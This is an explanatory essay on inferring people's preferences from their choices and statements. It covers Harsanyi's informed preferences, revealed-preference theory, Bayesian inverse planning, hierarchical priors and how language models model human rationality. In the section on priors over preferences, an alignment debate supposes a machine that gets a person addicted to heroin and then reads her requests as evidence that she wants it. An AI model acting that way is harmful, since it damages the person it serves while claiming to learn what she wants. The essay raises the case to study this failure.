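# Inferring what a person prefers from a theory of motivation, their choices and their claims

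## What is inferred, and from what

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do and say. One proposal starts with a theory of motivation, which is a set of assumptions, made before observing the person, about what people tend to want and how their wants produce choices and statements. The observer then treats the person's choices and statements as evidence and computes which preferences best explain them. For example, a friend might often praise opera but not have been to one in years. She may love it but be unable to afford tickets, dislike it but want to seem cultured, or like it but prefer to stay home. The observer would weigh each explanation by how well it fits her words and conduct and by how common it is among people in general.

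AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. It took up the problem because a system must learn what people want before it can serve them, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among the field's challenges. Earlier algorithms for inferring preferences assumed that people always plan and act optimally. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, the summary of a grant to the AI researcher Owain Evans, says this is typically false and gives the example that people plan routes worse than Google Maps does.

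### Actual, informed and spurious preferences

*Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist John Harsanyi, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from his informed preferences. His actual preferences are the ones "indicated by his choice behavior and by his verbal statements". His informed preferences are the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that B is, and B would do little against his type of pneumonia. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi calls an actual preference that disagrees with the informed one a mistaken preference.

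The proposal aims at actual preferences. Harsanyi thought that welfare economics and ethics should work with informed ones, because a person's present wishes may rest on serious errors. But the natural starting point for inferring informed preferences is what the person wants and believes now. Suppose the observer learns that Ron asks for B and that he falsely believes B cures pneumonia. "Ron prefers B" is then a poor summary, because Ron wants to recover and is mistaken about how. Once the observer has separated the want from the belief, they can often infer the informed preference by keeping the want and correcting the belief. Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, discusses a similar distinction between basic and derived preferences.

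Harsanyi would not count spurious preferences, which can come from compulsion or pretence, as real preferences. Some people with an obsessive-compulsive neurosis wash their hands very often. The washing may be partly voluntary, but Harsanyi attributes it to an inner compulsion that runs against what they truly prefer. Other people pretend to have preferences they consider fashionable or sophisticated, and may convince themselves, until they no longer know what they really prefer. The opera lover who never goes could be one of them. Compulsion mostly distorts choices and self-deception mostly distorts statements, so an observer who relies on only one kind of evidence is vulnerable to the fault that affects it.

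Harsanyi also describes a smoker, Jack, who decides after much soul-searching that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the risk to his health, but keeps smoking. His desire to smoke is in one sense the stronger one, since he usually gives in to it, and it may also feel stronger. Yet Jack says that he would much prefer to quit, and he has sought medical help to do it. From this statement and the request for help, Harsanyi concludes that quitting is Jack's genuine preference, even though Jack has chosen to smoke many times. This inference assumes that asking for help is better evidence of what a person prefers than giving in to an urge.

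The case fits poorly with Harsanyi's remark that actual preferences, unlike informed ones, are directly observable. We can observe the cigarettes, the words and the visit to the doctor, but not the preference itself. Harsanyi partly concedes this when he writes that people's choices reveal their preferences only if we assume that the choices indicate what they really prefer, which he thinks is not always so.

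### Revealed and stated preference

Economists call a preference "revealed" when an observer infers it from a choice, and "stated" when the person reports it in a survey or in conversation. For example, the friend had enough money for either an opera ticket or a dinner, and she bought the dinner, so an observer would infer that she preferred the dinner. Economists have mostly trusted revealed preferences more, because people can praise opera without spending money on a ticket, and the wording of a survey question can shift their answers.

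The distrust also has a longer history. The founders of the modern theory of consumer choice in the 1870s took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, which an outsider cannot observe. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that the economists of the 1930s and 1940s gave up the quantities and kept only rankings of better and worse. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson complained that the rankings had the same defect, and he found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the newest work. If we cannot learn from introspection how utility behaves, he argued, many people will doubt that we can learn from it how a person trades one good off against another.

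Samuelson instead proposed a condition on choices alone. If a person picks A when B is available, she picks B only when A is unavailable. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and an observer can check it against a record of purchases without asking what anyone feels. Hands quotes an advanced textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green that still describes the approach's reliance on choices as an attraction, because choices are directly observable and preferences are not.

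Historians disagree about how far Samuelson meant to move the theory away from mental states. Hands describes the original intention as moving it away entirely. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's doctoral work and finds him an advocate of preference rankings from about the middle of 1938, which makes the usual picture of a young man out to abolish utility misleading. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats revealed preference as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. The name has covered both a modest rule about which evidence to use and a much stronger claim about what a preference is.

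### Mental states or summaries of choices

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two ideas. The first is that economists should test their theories only against choices, and the second is that economic theories should recognise nothing as existing beyond choices and patterns of choice. One can accept the first, which is about evidence, and reject the second. Archaeologists similarly study how people lived, although their only evidence is pots, pans and other remains.

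The second thesis is behaviourism about preference. Behaviourists take "she prefers coffee to tea" to describe a pattern in what she chooses, or would choose, while mentalists take it to ascribe a mental state that helps to cause her choices. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defends the mentalist view, on which preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to produce choices. The proposal needs a view like this. If a preference is just the pattern of choices, then the friend who would always pick the sofa does not prefer opera, and her praise of opera could at most help to predict choices that nobody has yet seen.

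Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from ordinary scientific practice. Our best theories of decision-making contain preference relations, utility functions and probabilities, which play the role of wants and beliefs. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories are committed to, such as electrons. So if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that preferences are real. Dietrich and List also reject the rule against using what people say as evidence. Sciences keep expanding the evidence they use, and Dietrich and List see no principled reason to exclude people's statements. They point out that in 1955 Harsanyi had already named two indicators of the utility other people attach to a situation: their choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

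They use a story from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute has practical consequences. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples yields both choices. He is being polite, but his choices fit several explanations of his politeness. He might have preferences over apples in their social setting, follow a rule of manners against his inclination, or want his host's good opinion. If these explanations imply the same choices, a strict behaviourist has to treat them as one theory. A mentalist can say that one of them is correct and look for evidence by asking the guest or watching him in other settings.

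Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading for reasons that have little to do with old doubts about the mind. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and careful thought. A theory that describes consistent choice and leaves its causes open covers all of these, as well as the choices of rats and pigeons. Her main argument is about how finely decision theory has to describe the options. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting on the second day and wants to stay calm. A model that makes both choices consistent needs options along the lines of "coffee, on a day with an important meeting, with enough left for the flatmate". Thoma doubts that people generally form attitudes to anything so specific. They have coarser attitudes, such as a liking for the taste of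 coffee and a wish to stay calm, and these explain what they drink.

This leaves room for the proposal because Thoma's behaviourism, unlike the strict version, allows for the coarser attitudes behind a person's choices. She thinks decision theory is useful partly because it helps an observer infer those attitudes, and they are what one would want to know about the opera lover anyway. But if she is right, a ranking of fully described outcomes may match nothing in the person's head, and an observer would do better to build the ranking from a smaller number of wants than to infer it directly.

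Whichever account is right, a claim about what someone prefers has to predict something. The forum post *Conditional revealed preference* argues that a claim about someone's actual values should predict what they would do in substantially different situations, for example if they had different information. If the friend stays away from the opera only because of the price, she should go if she is given a free ticket.

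### The inference as a formula

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers represent the preferences and need not measure pleasure or anything else. In the standard theory, people facing uncertain outcomes choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change any of these choices.

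Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe preference inference as running a decision process backwards. A model of choice leads from a utility function U to the choices that a person with that function would probably make. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, leads from the choices back to U:

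P(U | data) = P(data | U) × P(U) / P(data)

P(U) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis U before seeing the data. P(data | U) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if U is true. P(U | data) is the posterior, the probability of U after seeing the data. P(data) is the same for every U and only makes the posteriors add up to one, so one can drop it and replace the equals sign with ∝ ("proportional to").

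The full proposal has to allow for more than preferences. As Evans stresses, choices also depend on a person's beliefs and plans, and statements depend on motives for speaking. Let T stand for all these psychological parameters. Then

P(U, T | choices, claims) ∝ P(U, T) × P(choices | U, T) × P(claims | U, T)

The first factor is the prior over combinations of wants and psychology. The second is the choice model, which gives the probability of each choice for given preferences, beliefs and biases. The third is the claim model, which does the same for statements. Together, the three factors express the theory of motivation mathematically. Multiplying the last two is valid only if choices and claims are independent given U and T, meaning that once an observer knows what the person wants and how she thinks and talks, learning what she did gives no further information about what she said. This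 condition fails for someone who goes to the opera only because she has told everybody that she will.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of people like the opera lover prefer a night at the opera to a night at home, and that 40% talk about such things to impress, whatever they prefer. The probability of staying away all year is 0.1 for someone who prefers opera and 0.9 for someone who prefers home.

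| Hypothesis | Prior | Stays away | Praises opera | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers opera, speaks candidly | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0144 | 5% |
| Prefers opera, speaks to impress | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0108 | 4% |
| Prefers home, speaks candidly | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0378 | 13% |
| Prefers home, speaks to impress | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2268 | 78% |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of about 9% that she prefers opera. The observer also learns about T, since the probability that she speaks to impress rises from 40% to 82%. Suppose only the choice model changes, so that tickets are expensive and opera lovers stay away all year with probability 0.7. The same claim and the same absence then give a probability of 40% that she prefers opera, which is higher than the initial 30%.

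More evidence will settle some of these questions and leave others exactly where they were. Preferences are identified by a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one answer. Suppose that two hypotheses, H1 and H2, each a combination of U and T, give every possible observation the same probability. The likelihoods then cancel, and however long the observer watches,

P(H1 | data) / P(H2 | data) = P(H1) / P(H2)

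Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but the data do not help choose between the two hypotheses. This matters in the case of the dinner guest, where the rival hypotheses disagree about what he wants, but not when H1 and H2 differ only in the scale of the utility numbers. Dietrich and List recommend richer evidence, such as new choice situations or the guest's own account of his reasons. That can help, but choices alone do not determine a person's preferences unless something restricts the rest of their psychology, and that same psychology shapes the account they give. The observer therefore has to supply the restriction by making assumptions about people at the start.

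## The theory of motivation: what is assumed before any observation

A theory of motivation gives the probability of each set of preferences before the observer knows anything about the person, and it describes how preferences produce choices and statements. In the opera example, the share of people who prefer a night at the opera gave the probability of that preference before any observation, and the probabilities of staying away all year described part of how preferences produce choices.

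### Why a prior over preferences is not enough

A common suggestion in AI alignment is to give the machine a prior over human preferences and let it update. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that such a prior is of little use, because almost the whole problem is how to update it. Updating requires an assumption that connects behaviour to wants, which Armstrong calls a bridging law.

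Armstrong's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal game in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward function but only the person knows what it is. The bridging law is usually that the person knows her true reward function and acts on it rationally, apart from random slips. Under this law, a machine that got her addicted to heroin would afterwards have good evidence that she wants heroin, because she would keep asking for it. Assuming that she has only a noisy idea of her reward function would not help, since he thinks people's errors are not random. He accepts a third law, that people have an imperfect impression of what they want and are biased, but this law is badly incomplete because it does not specify the imperfections or the biases, or even what counts as the same person rather than a replacement made by brain surgery.

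Armstrong concludes that the machine needs a joint prior over preferences and policies, where a policy is a full description of what the person would do in every situation. Write π for the policy. What a person does bears on her preferences U only through her policy, so

P(U | data) = Σ P(U | π) × P(π | data), summed over all policies π

Watching someone improves the second factor but not the first, which is the probability of her preferences given everything she would ever do. The observer has to fix that probability before the first observation. Even if an observer knew exactly when Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, would light a cigarette and when he would call the doctor, the probability that Jack prefers to quit would still be whatever the observer had assumed for people with that policy. Armstrong adds that choosing a joint prior requires essentially the same assumptions as getting around another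 of his results, that simplicity does not single out the right answer.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the heroin example in the comments. He thought a machine would set out to rig the evidence only if it had two parts, one estimating the person's reward function by a fixed rule and a smarter one acting to score well on that estimate. A single system that solves the whole game is a consistent Bayesian, so it cannot expect an experiment to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Armstrong answered that nothing here counts as rigging under the machine's bridging law. Shah granted that a single system with the wrong law might give someone heroin to find out whether he likes it, take his requests for more as evidence that he does, and keep supplying it. The two disagree about whether the machine would seek out the misleading evidence, but they agree that it would draw the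 wrong conclusion.

### Drives and basic desires

Biology and psychology can help with the first job. Harsanyi traced preferences to basic drives that are much the same from person to person, and to what each person learns about satisfying them. An observer could therefore assume before meeting someone that she wants food, safety and company, but not that she has acquired a taste for opera.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look for the shared part in the brain. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described emotional systems that humans have in common with other mammals, such as fear, care for the young and play. Sarma and Hay roughly divide human values into these mammalian values, human cognition, and the results of long social and cultural history. An AI system that started with the mammalian part would not have to learn from data that people avoid what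 frightens them.

These priors are too general for most of the questions an observer would ask. Knowing that mammals play and seek company gives an observer hardly any reason to think that someone would prefer a night at the opera to a night at home with friends. The observer also needs to know how strong one want is relative to another and how reliably people act on it, which a list of drives doesn't show. We also can't tell from biology alone which drives to count as preferences. Jack's craving for cigarettes has an obvious biological basis, yet Harsanyi decided that Jack's genuine preference was to quit.

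### Estimates from other people

Data on other people can supply the missing strengths. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, studied 111 people who had each made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries with known probabilities and 24 choices about whether to buy insurance. Gao and colleagues wanted to infer each person's attitude to risk from the lottery choices and then use it to judge whether her insurance choices were good by her own standards.

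Their choice model describes each person with four numbers. The first, r, measures how quickly extra money loses value for her: at r = 0 every dollar is worth the same, and higher values make her more averse to risk. Two more numbers describe how she distorts probabilities, and the last describes how erratically she chooses. To estimate r, they build what statisticians call a hierarchical prior:

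1. Assume that each person's r comes from a normal distribution that describes the whole group, with mean m and variance σ².
2. Give m and σ² priors so wide that they commit the observer to almost nothing. For m, this is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100.
3. Use everyone's choices to estimate m, σ² and each person's r together. In effect, the group's data determine m and σ², which then serve as the prior for each member.

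The other three numbers are treated the same way, but on a logarithmic scale, which keeps them positive. The full model has 8 numbers for the group and 4 for each of the 111 people, or 452 in total.

The result for each person is a compromise between her own choices and those of the group. In the simplest case, where all the distributions are normal,

estimate of r = w × (estimate from her choices alone) + (1 − w) × m, with w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

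Here s is the standard error of the estimate from a woman's choices alone. Suppose that estimate is 1.2, which is very cautious, that the group mean is 0.4, and that σ is 0.35, the spread that Gao and colleagues found. If s is also 0.35, then w is one half and the combined estimate is 0.8. If her choices are noisier and s is 0.7, then w falls to 0.2 and the combined estimate to 0.56. Statisticians call this pull towards the group mean shrinkage.

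The older method fitted each person separately by maximum likelihood, which means finding the single set of numbers that makes that person's choices most probable. With the most general model, it failed to produce estimates for 31 of the 111 people, while the hierarchical model produced them for everyone. For three people, the older method put r between 3 and 4.5, and the hierarchical model put it between 0.1 and 0.4. The lower values are more plausible given everyone else's choices. But the hierarchical model would also pull the estimate towards the middle of the group for someone who really was as cautious as the higher values imply, and we cannot tell from these data whether any of the three was.

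Using the group's data also lets an observer ask each person fewer questions. Gao and colleagues scored each person by the share of the possible benefit she obtained from her insurance choices. Scores based on 20 randomly selected lottery questions per person correlated at 0.79 with the original scores, which used 80. With 40 questions, the correlation was 0.90. Both sets of scores come from the same model and partly overlapping data, so the correlations are evidence that the scores are stable, but not that they are accurate.

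The method depends on what the observer assumes about the group. If the group is split into two camps, a prior with a single peak can pull the estimates for members of both towards a middle position that few people hold. Gao and colleagues recommend a prior with several types in such cases. They also advise caution whenever a person's own data are few or noisy.

The observer also has to choose the group. In an earlier version of the paper, Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020) imagine a researcher planning a field trial of health insurance in rural Ethiopia who has data on risk preferences only from American university students. They think it would be unethical to go ahead on that basis. Experiments with money in Ethiopia would give a better prior, and experiments there with real but non-fatal health risks would be closer still to the insurance decision. Even then, they would probably keep the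 data from the money experiments. A Bayesian can combine all these sources, but has to judge how closely each one resembles the case being studied. The opera example has the same difficulty, because it assumed that 30% of "people like the opera lover" prefer opera without saying who is like her.

### Which motives to include

An observer can use a hierarchical prior to estimate the strength of each motive in a utility function, but not to discover a motive that the observer left out. *Inferring Hidden Motives*, by Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, therefore compares 526 candidate utility functions for how people value their own gains and a stranger's.

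They give a simple example of why the form of the function matters. Let x be a person's own payoff and y the stranger's, and suppose that

U = ax + by − c(x − y)

where a is self-interest, b is altruism and c is a dislike of being ahead. Rearranging gives U = (a − c)x + (b + c)y. Someone with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and c = 0.1 will then make exactly the same choices as someone with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and c = 0. An observer with this theory could never separate generosity from discomfort at being better off. Stanley and colleagues break the tie by giving separate weights to being ahead and being behind.

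The main experiment used a simple game. One player chooses between two options, each of which gives some points to her and some to another player, who cannot affect the outcome. The payoffs varied at random between 1 and 5 points. In many earlier experiments, people had divided a fixed sum, so giving to a poorer player always reduced the gap between the two players as well. This made it hard to separate the desire to help the other player from the desire to reduce inequality. The 73 undergraduate participants met the same counterparts repeatedly and alternated between choosing and predicting what the other would choose. Each gave about 120 responses.

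Stanley and colleagues generated the 526 functions by switching 17 features on or off, such as whether to include altruism. They then scored each function on how well it fitted the responses, with a penalty for extra parameters. The winner has seven parameters:

U(A) = V₁(x_A − x_B)^γ₁ + V₂(y_A − y_B)^γ₂ − α max(y_A − x_A, 0)^γ₃ − β max(x_A − y_A, 0)^γ₃

x_A and y_A are the payoffs to the chooser and the stranger under option A, and x_B and y_B are their payoffs under B. V₁ is self-interest and V₂ is altruism. The weight α measures the dislike of being behind, and β measures the dislike of being ahead. Economists often call these envy and guilt. An exponent above 1 makes large differences count more than proportionally. The best-known functions from economics did badly in this comparison, with the highest-placed ranking 255th.

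The fitted weights describe the choosers, and the predictions show what people expected of a stranger before they had seen the stranger choose.

| Motive | Average among choosers | Average initial expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (V₁) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism (V₂) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | 0.26 | −0.04 |

People have their own theory of motivation. They were right that self-interest dominates, but they expected strangers to mind being behind more than being ahead, while the choosers minded being ahead more. The preferences people showed as choosers did not correlate significantly with their expectations as predictors, so they were not simply assuming that others were like themselves.

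Stanley and colleagues suggest that later studies could use the distribution they found as a prior. Its wide spread matters as much as its averages. Altruism averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.27, and about a third of choosers put a negative weight on the stranger's payoff. An observer who started from this distribution would expect mild concern for strangers but would not be very surprised by spite.

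There are reasons to use it cautiously, though. According to the paper's abstract, people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This is an average of individual ratios for only 30 participants, after excluding those with negative weights. The same 30 put about 75% of their combined weight on themselves, a ratio of about three to one. A few people with altruism weights near zero can make an average of ratios very high.

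The individual estimates are also more reliable for some parameters than for others. When Stanley and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers with known parameters, the correlation between true and estimated values was above 0.8 for self-interest and altruism but below 0.4 for two of the three exponents. A different function, in which people judge payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3 points, fitted 37 of the 73 participants better than the function that fitted best overall. Because the players knew they might meet again, some of the apparent kindness and spite may have been strategic.

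In a separate experiment on whether people sort others into types, Stanley and colleagues asked 83 participants to predict the choices of four computer-controlled characters: one utilitarian, one selfish, one competitive and one that sought to lower its own payoff. A model with a continuous range of possible preferences predicted participants' answers much better than any of over 15,000 models with a handful of types. This is evidence about how people reason about others, but it does not settle which prior would be most accurate, since the characters did come in four types.

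### The simplest explanation

An observer might hope to avoid collecting all this data by preferring simple explanations. Freeman (2007) defends such a scheme in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, for an AI that would act on what people want. The AI considers many possible explanations of everything it has seen people do, each covering their goals, their beliefs and how these lead to action. It weights them by a "speed prior", which favours explanations that a short program can compute quickly. The simplest explanations that fit the behaviour then get the most weight. This scheme does both jobs of a theory of motivation at once and meets Armstrong's later demand for a joint prior.

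Wei Dai, who was on the mailing list where Freeman posted, asked what the AI would do if someone said "please get an apple for me". What the speaker wants from the AI depends on what he expects it to do, which depends on what the AI thinks he expects. Freeman replied that each candidate explanation includes a guess about what the speaker believes the AI will do. Any further rounds of reflection happen inside that guess, and they have to stop somewhere because the AI favors simple explanations. He could not say whether the AI would buy the apple or pick it, because that would depend on everything it had seen people do before, and he did not have "enough brainpower to run the AI's algorithm".

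Dai also pointed out that a person's choices do not fix the scale of her utilities, so they do not show how to weigh her wants against someone else's. Freeman proposed making every utility a whole number within fixed limits, such as 0 to 1023, and then averaging across people. The limits rule out many rescalings, but they also build in an assumption about how strongly different people can want things, and observing one person's choices could not support that assumption. Freeman argued that we make such comparisons all the time, and that most people would agree that his desire to stay alive tomorrow is greater than Dai's desire to eat dinner.

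In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, the blogger Peter (2007) thought the scheme came close to what we would need if computing power were unlimited. But he could not find a clear explanation of how the AI would get from behaviour to utility functions, though he had not read the source code. The more basic worry is that the simplest account of a person's behaviour may be false. Evolution, upbringing and accident shape people's wants and errors, and there is no obvious reason why the true account of them should be the simplest.

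### What language models learn from text

Large language models learn an implicit theory of motivation from text in which people describe what they want and explain why others acted as they did. A model trained on enough of this text can answer questions about both. The theory covers far more of life than lotteries or games with points, but because it isn't written down, researchers have to infer it from the model's predictions.

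*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, on a large dataset of human choices between gambles. The models had both to predict people's choices and to choose as a person would. Their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose the gamble with the highest average payoff, than to what people had chosen.

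In a second test, the models inferred a person's preferences from her choices, and their inferences correlated highly with those of human participants. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that people, too, tend to assume that others act rationally when they interpret their behaviour. So the models seem to have learned how people think about each other, roughly as one would expect from training on text. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may predict choices better.

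An accurate imitation of human judgement is useful for some purposes, such as guessing how people will take a remark. But when it is used as a theory for inferring preferences, it repeats the mistakes of the people it imitates. If someone takes a bad gamble because she misread the odds, an observer who assumes she chose rationally will tend to conclude that she likes risk, and an accurate imitation of that observer will tend to conclude the same.

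## Reading preferences from choices

How much an observer can learn from someone's choice depends on how reliably people choose what they prefer. An observer could identify a person's favourite option from one choice if people always picked their favourite, but could learn nothing from any number of choices if people picked at random. Most work on preference inference uses a choice model between these extremes, in which people sometimes pick an option they like less, but do so less often when they like it much less.

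### The Boltzmann rule

Under the Boltzmann rule, a person with utility function U chooses option a with probability

P(a | U) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′)), summed over all available options a′

The number β is the precision. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. The model's name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy. Economists call it the logit model.

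Suppose an observer is unsure whether someone prefers x or y. Hypothesis H1 gives x a utility of 1 and y a utility of 0, H2 gives the reverse, and the two have equal priors. At a precision of 1, someone who fits H1 chooses x with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73, and someone who fits H2 chooses it with probability 0.27. After one choice of x, the probability of H1 is therefore 0.73. Each further choice of x multiplies the odds by e, and each choice of y divides them by e. After n choices of x and m choices of y,

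P(H1 | choices) / P(H2 | choices) = exp(β(n − m))

| Choices observed | Probability of H1 at β = 1 | Probability of H1 at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x once | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| x three times | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| x three times, y once | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The same three choices make an observer nearly certain of someone's preferences at one precision but barely change the observer's beliefs at the other. So an observer who doesn't know how carefully someone chooses also doesn't know how much her choices reveal.

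Observing more choices helps only partly, because the precision β and the utility U appear in the rule only as a product. If we double every utility and halve the precision, all the probabilities stay the same. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. The usual remedy is to fix either the precision or the scale of the utilities by convention.

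A single choice is also better evidence of which option a person prefers than of how strongly she prefers it. An observer can estimate the strength from how often she chooses each option, since someone who takes x 95 times out of 100 has a gap in βU about three times as large as someone who takes it 73 times. The time she takes to choose, which a record of her choices alone omits, is another clue. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) notes that faster responses indicate stronger preferences.

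### From single choices to sequences of actions

Many actions are steps in a plan. Someone who walks east usually does so to get somewhere, so the observer has to work out where each step could lead.

Suppose a woman stands on a street with a bakery three blocks to the east and a bookshop three blocks to the west. Reaching the shop she wants is worth 10 to her, and each block she walks subtracts 1 from that. If she wants the bakery, walking a block east is worth 7, because she will walk three blocks in all. Walking a block west is worth 5, because she will then have to turn back and will walk five blocks in all. The 7 and the 5 are action values, usually written Q. Each includes everything that follows from the action, assuming the person acts as well as possible afterwards.

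The observer can now put Q in place of U in the Boltzmann rule. At a precision of 1, the woman walks east with probability 0.88 if she wants the bakery and 0.12 if she wants the bookshop. If the observer starts from equal priors, seeing her walk one block east raises the probability that she wants the bakery to 0.88, and a second block raises it to 0.98, before she has bought anything. If both shops were three blocks to the east, the observer would learn nothing from the same two blocks about which one she wanted.

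Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people infer goals in roughly this way when they watch others move around. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the situations the person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where each action leads.
2. List the goals or utility functions she might have, and give each a prior probability.
3. For each candidate, solve the planning problem to get the value of every action in every situation.
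4. Turn these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
5. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions she took, multiply by the prior, and rescale so that the results for all candidates add up to one.

This works when the observer can list the candidates. But if each of 100 places on a map could have any of ten reward values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ reward functions to check. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions:

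1. Start with any reward function R and compute the best policy for it.
2. Change R slightly, for example by raising the reward of one place by a small amount, to get R′.
3. Compute the action values under R′. If the old policy is no longer the best one, improve it until it is.
4. Compute the prior times the likelihood for both functions. Move to R′ if its product is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stay at R.
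5. Repeat many times and record every function visited.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the record approximates the full posterior. This is an example of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods for approximating distributions that are too large to compute directly. The third step saves a lot of computation because a small change in the rewards often doesn't change the best policy.

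### How people read each other's choices

People start inferring preferences from choices early in life. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognise by around 18 months that others can have preferences different from their own. By preschool age, they also infer a preference when someone's picks differ from what random picking would produce. *The Child as Econometrician* explains several of these findings with a choice model from economics, assuming that children expect people to pick whatever gives them the greatest utility.

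*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports the most detailed test with adults. Their choice model is the Boltzmann rule with a precision of 1, and the utility of a bag of candy is the sum of the utilities of its pieces. They include randomness to allow for factors the observer can't see, so an apparent error need not be a mistake by the chooser.

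In one worked example, each kind of candy has a utility of 1 or 2, and the prior probability that it is 2 is 0.4. The observer wants to know how much someone likes candy X.

| Observed choice | Probability that X has utility 2 |
|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 0.40 |
| X and A, over B | 0.45 |
| X, over A | 0.51 |
| X, over A and over B | 0.56 |

The first choice leaves the probability at 0.40 because the person would have got X either way. In the second, she may have wanted A, or simply more candy. The third and fourth are better evidence because X is all she got, and in the fourth she also turned down a second alternative.

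For the experiment, Jern and colleagues drew up 47 such choices, with up to five options and five kinds of candy, and printed each on a card. They asked 43 undergraduates to order the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Another 42 ordered the same choices, with electric shocks to different parts of the body in place of candy, by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The rank correlation between the model's order and the average human order was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers had not fitted any of the model's parameters to these answers.

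They also tested whether people might use only part of Bayes' rule. Ordering the candy cards by how likely each choice would be for someone who liked X best gave a correlation of −0.51. This ranks choices that anyone would make highly, such as taking the only bag available. Ordering the cards by how surprising each choice was gave a correlation of 0.74, but this also ranks choices highly when they are unusual for reasons unrelated to X.

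The result supports inverting a choice model in general more than it supports the Boltzmann rule in particular. When Jern and colleagues replaced the exponential formula with one in which the probability of choosing a bag is proportional to its utility, the correlation for candy was still 0.96. A similar linear formula did worse for shocks, with a correlation of 0.71.

The average order also hides differences between people, especially for shocks. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report of the experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, grouped the shock participants by how similar their orderings were. Of the 29 who fell into groups, 20 were in groups that an inverted choice model fitted best. The other nine were in groups better fitted by simple rules of thumb, such as counting how many shocks the person had accepted. In the later paper, a statistical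 model that combined ten such rules reached 0.88 on shock choices it had not been fitted to, almost as good as the inverted choice model. For candy it reached only 0.85, against 0.98 for the inverted choice model.

Inverting a choice model can also settle cases in which rules of thumb conflict. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson proposed two such rules. A choice is better evidence that someone likes X if she got little else with it, and if she gave up a lot to get it. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A over two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes X alone over two other single candies. Rachel got less besides X, but Lee gave up more, and Newtson's theory gave no way to choose between the rules. Inverting the choice model gives slightly stronger evidence that Rachel likes X. If she loves X, she would not prefer either of the other candies, while Lee could love X and still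 prefer a bag with two candies he likes. Participants in a study by Jern and colleagues also thought that Rachel liked X more. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people do not expect others to pick the best option every time, which gives some support for including error in the choice model.

### False beliefs and temptation

The errors in the Boltzmann rule are random, so they tend to cancel out over many observations. Evans and colleagues object that many human errors are systematic and don't cancel out. If someone smokes every day and regrets it, an observer who allows only for random error will become more and more certain that she wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues therefore add false beliefs and inconsistency over time to the choice model, and infer these together with the preferences.

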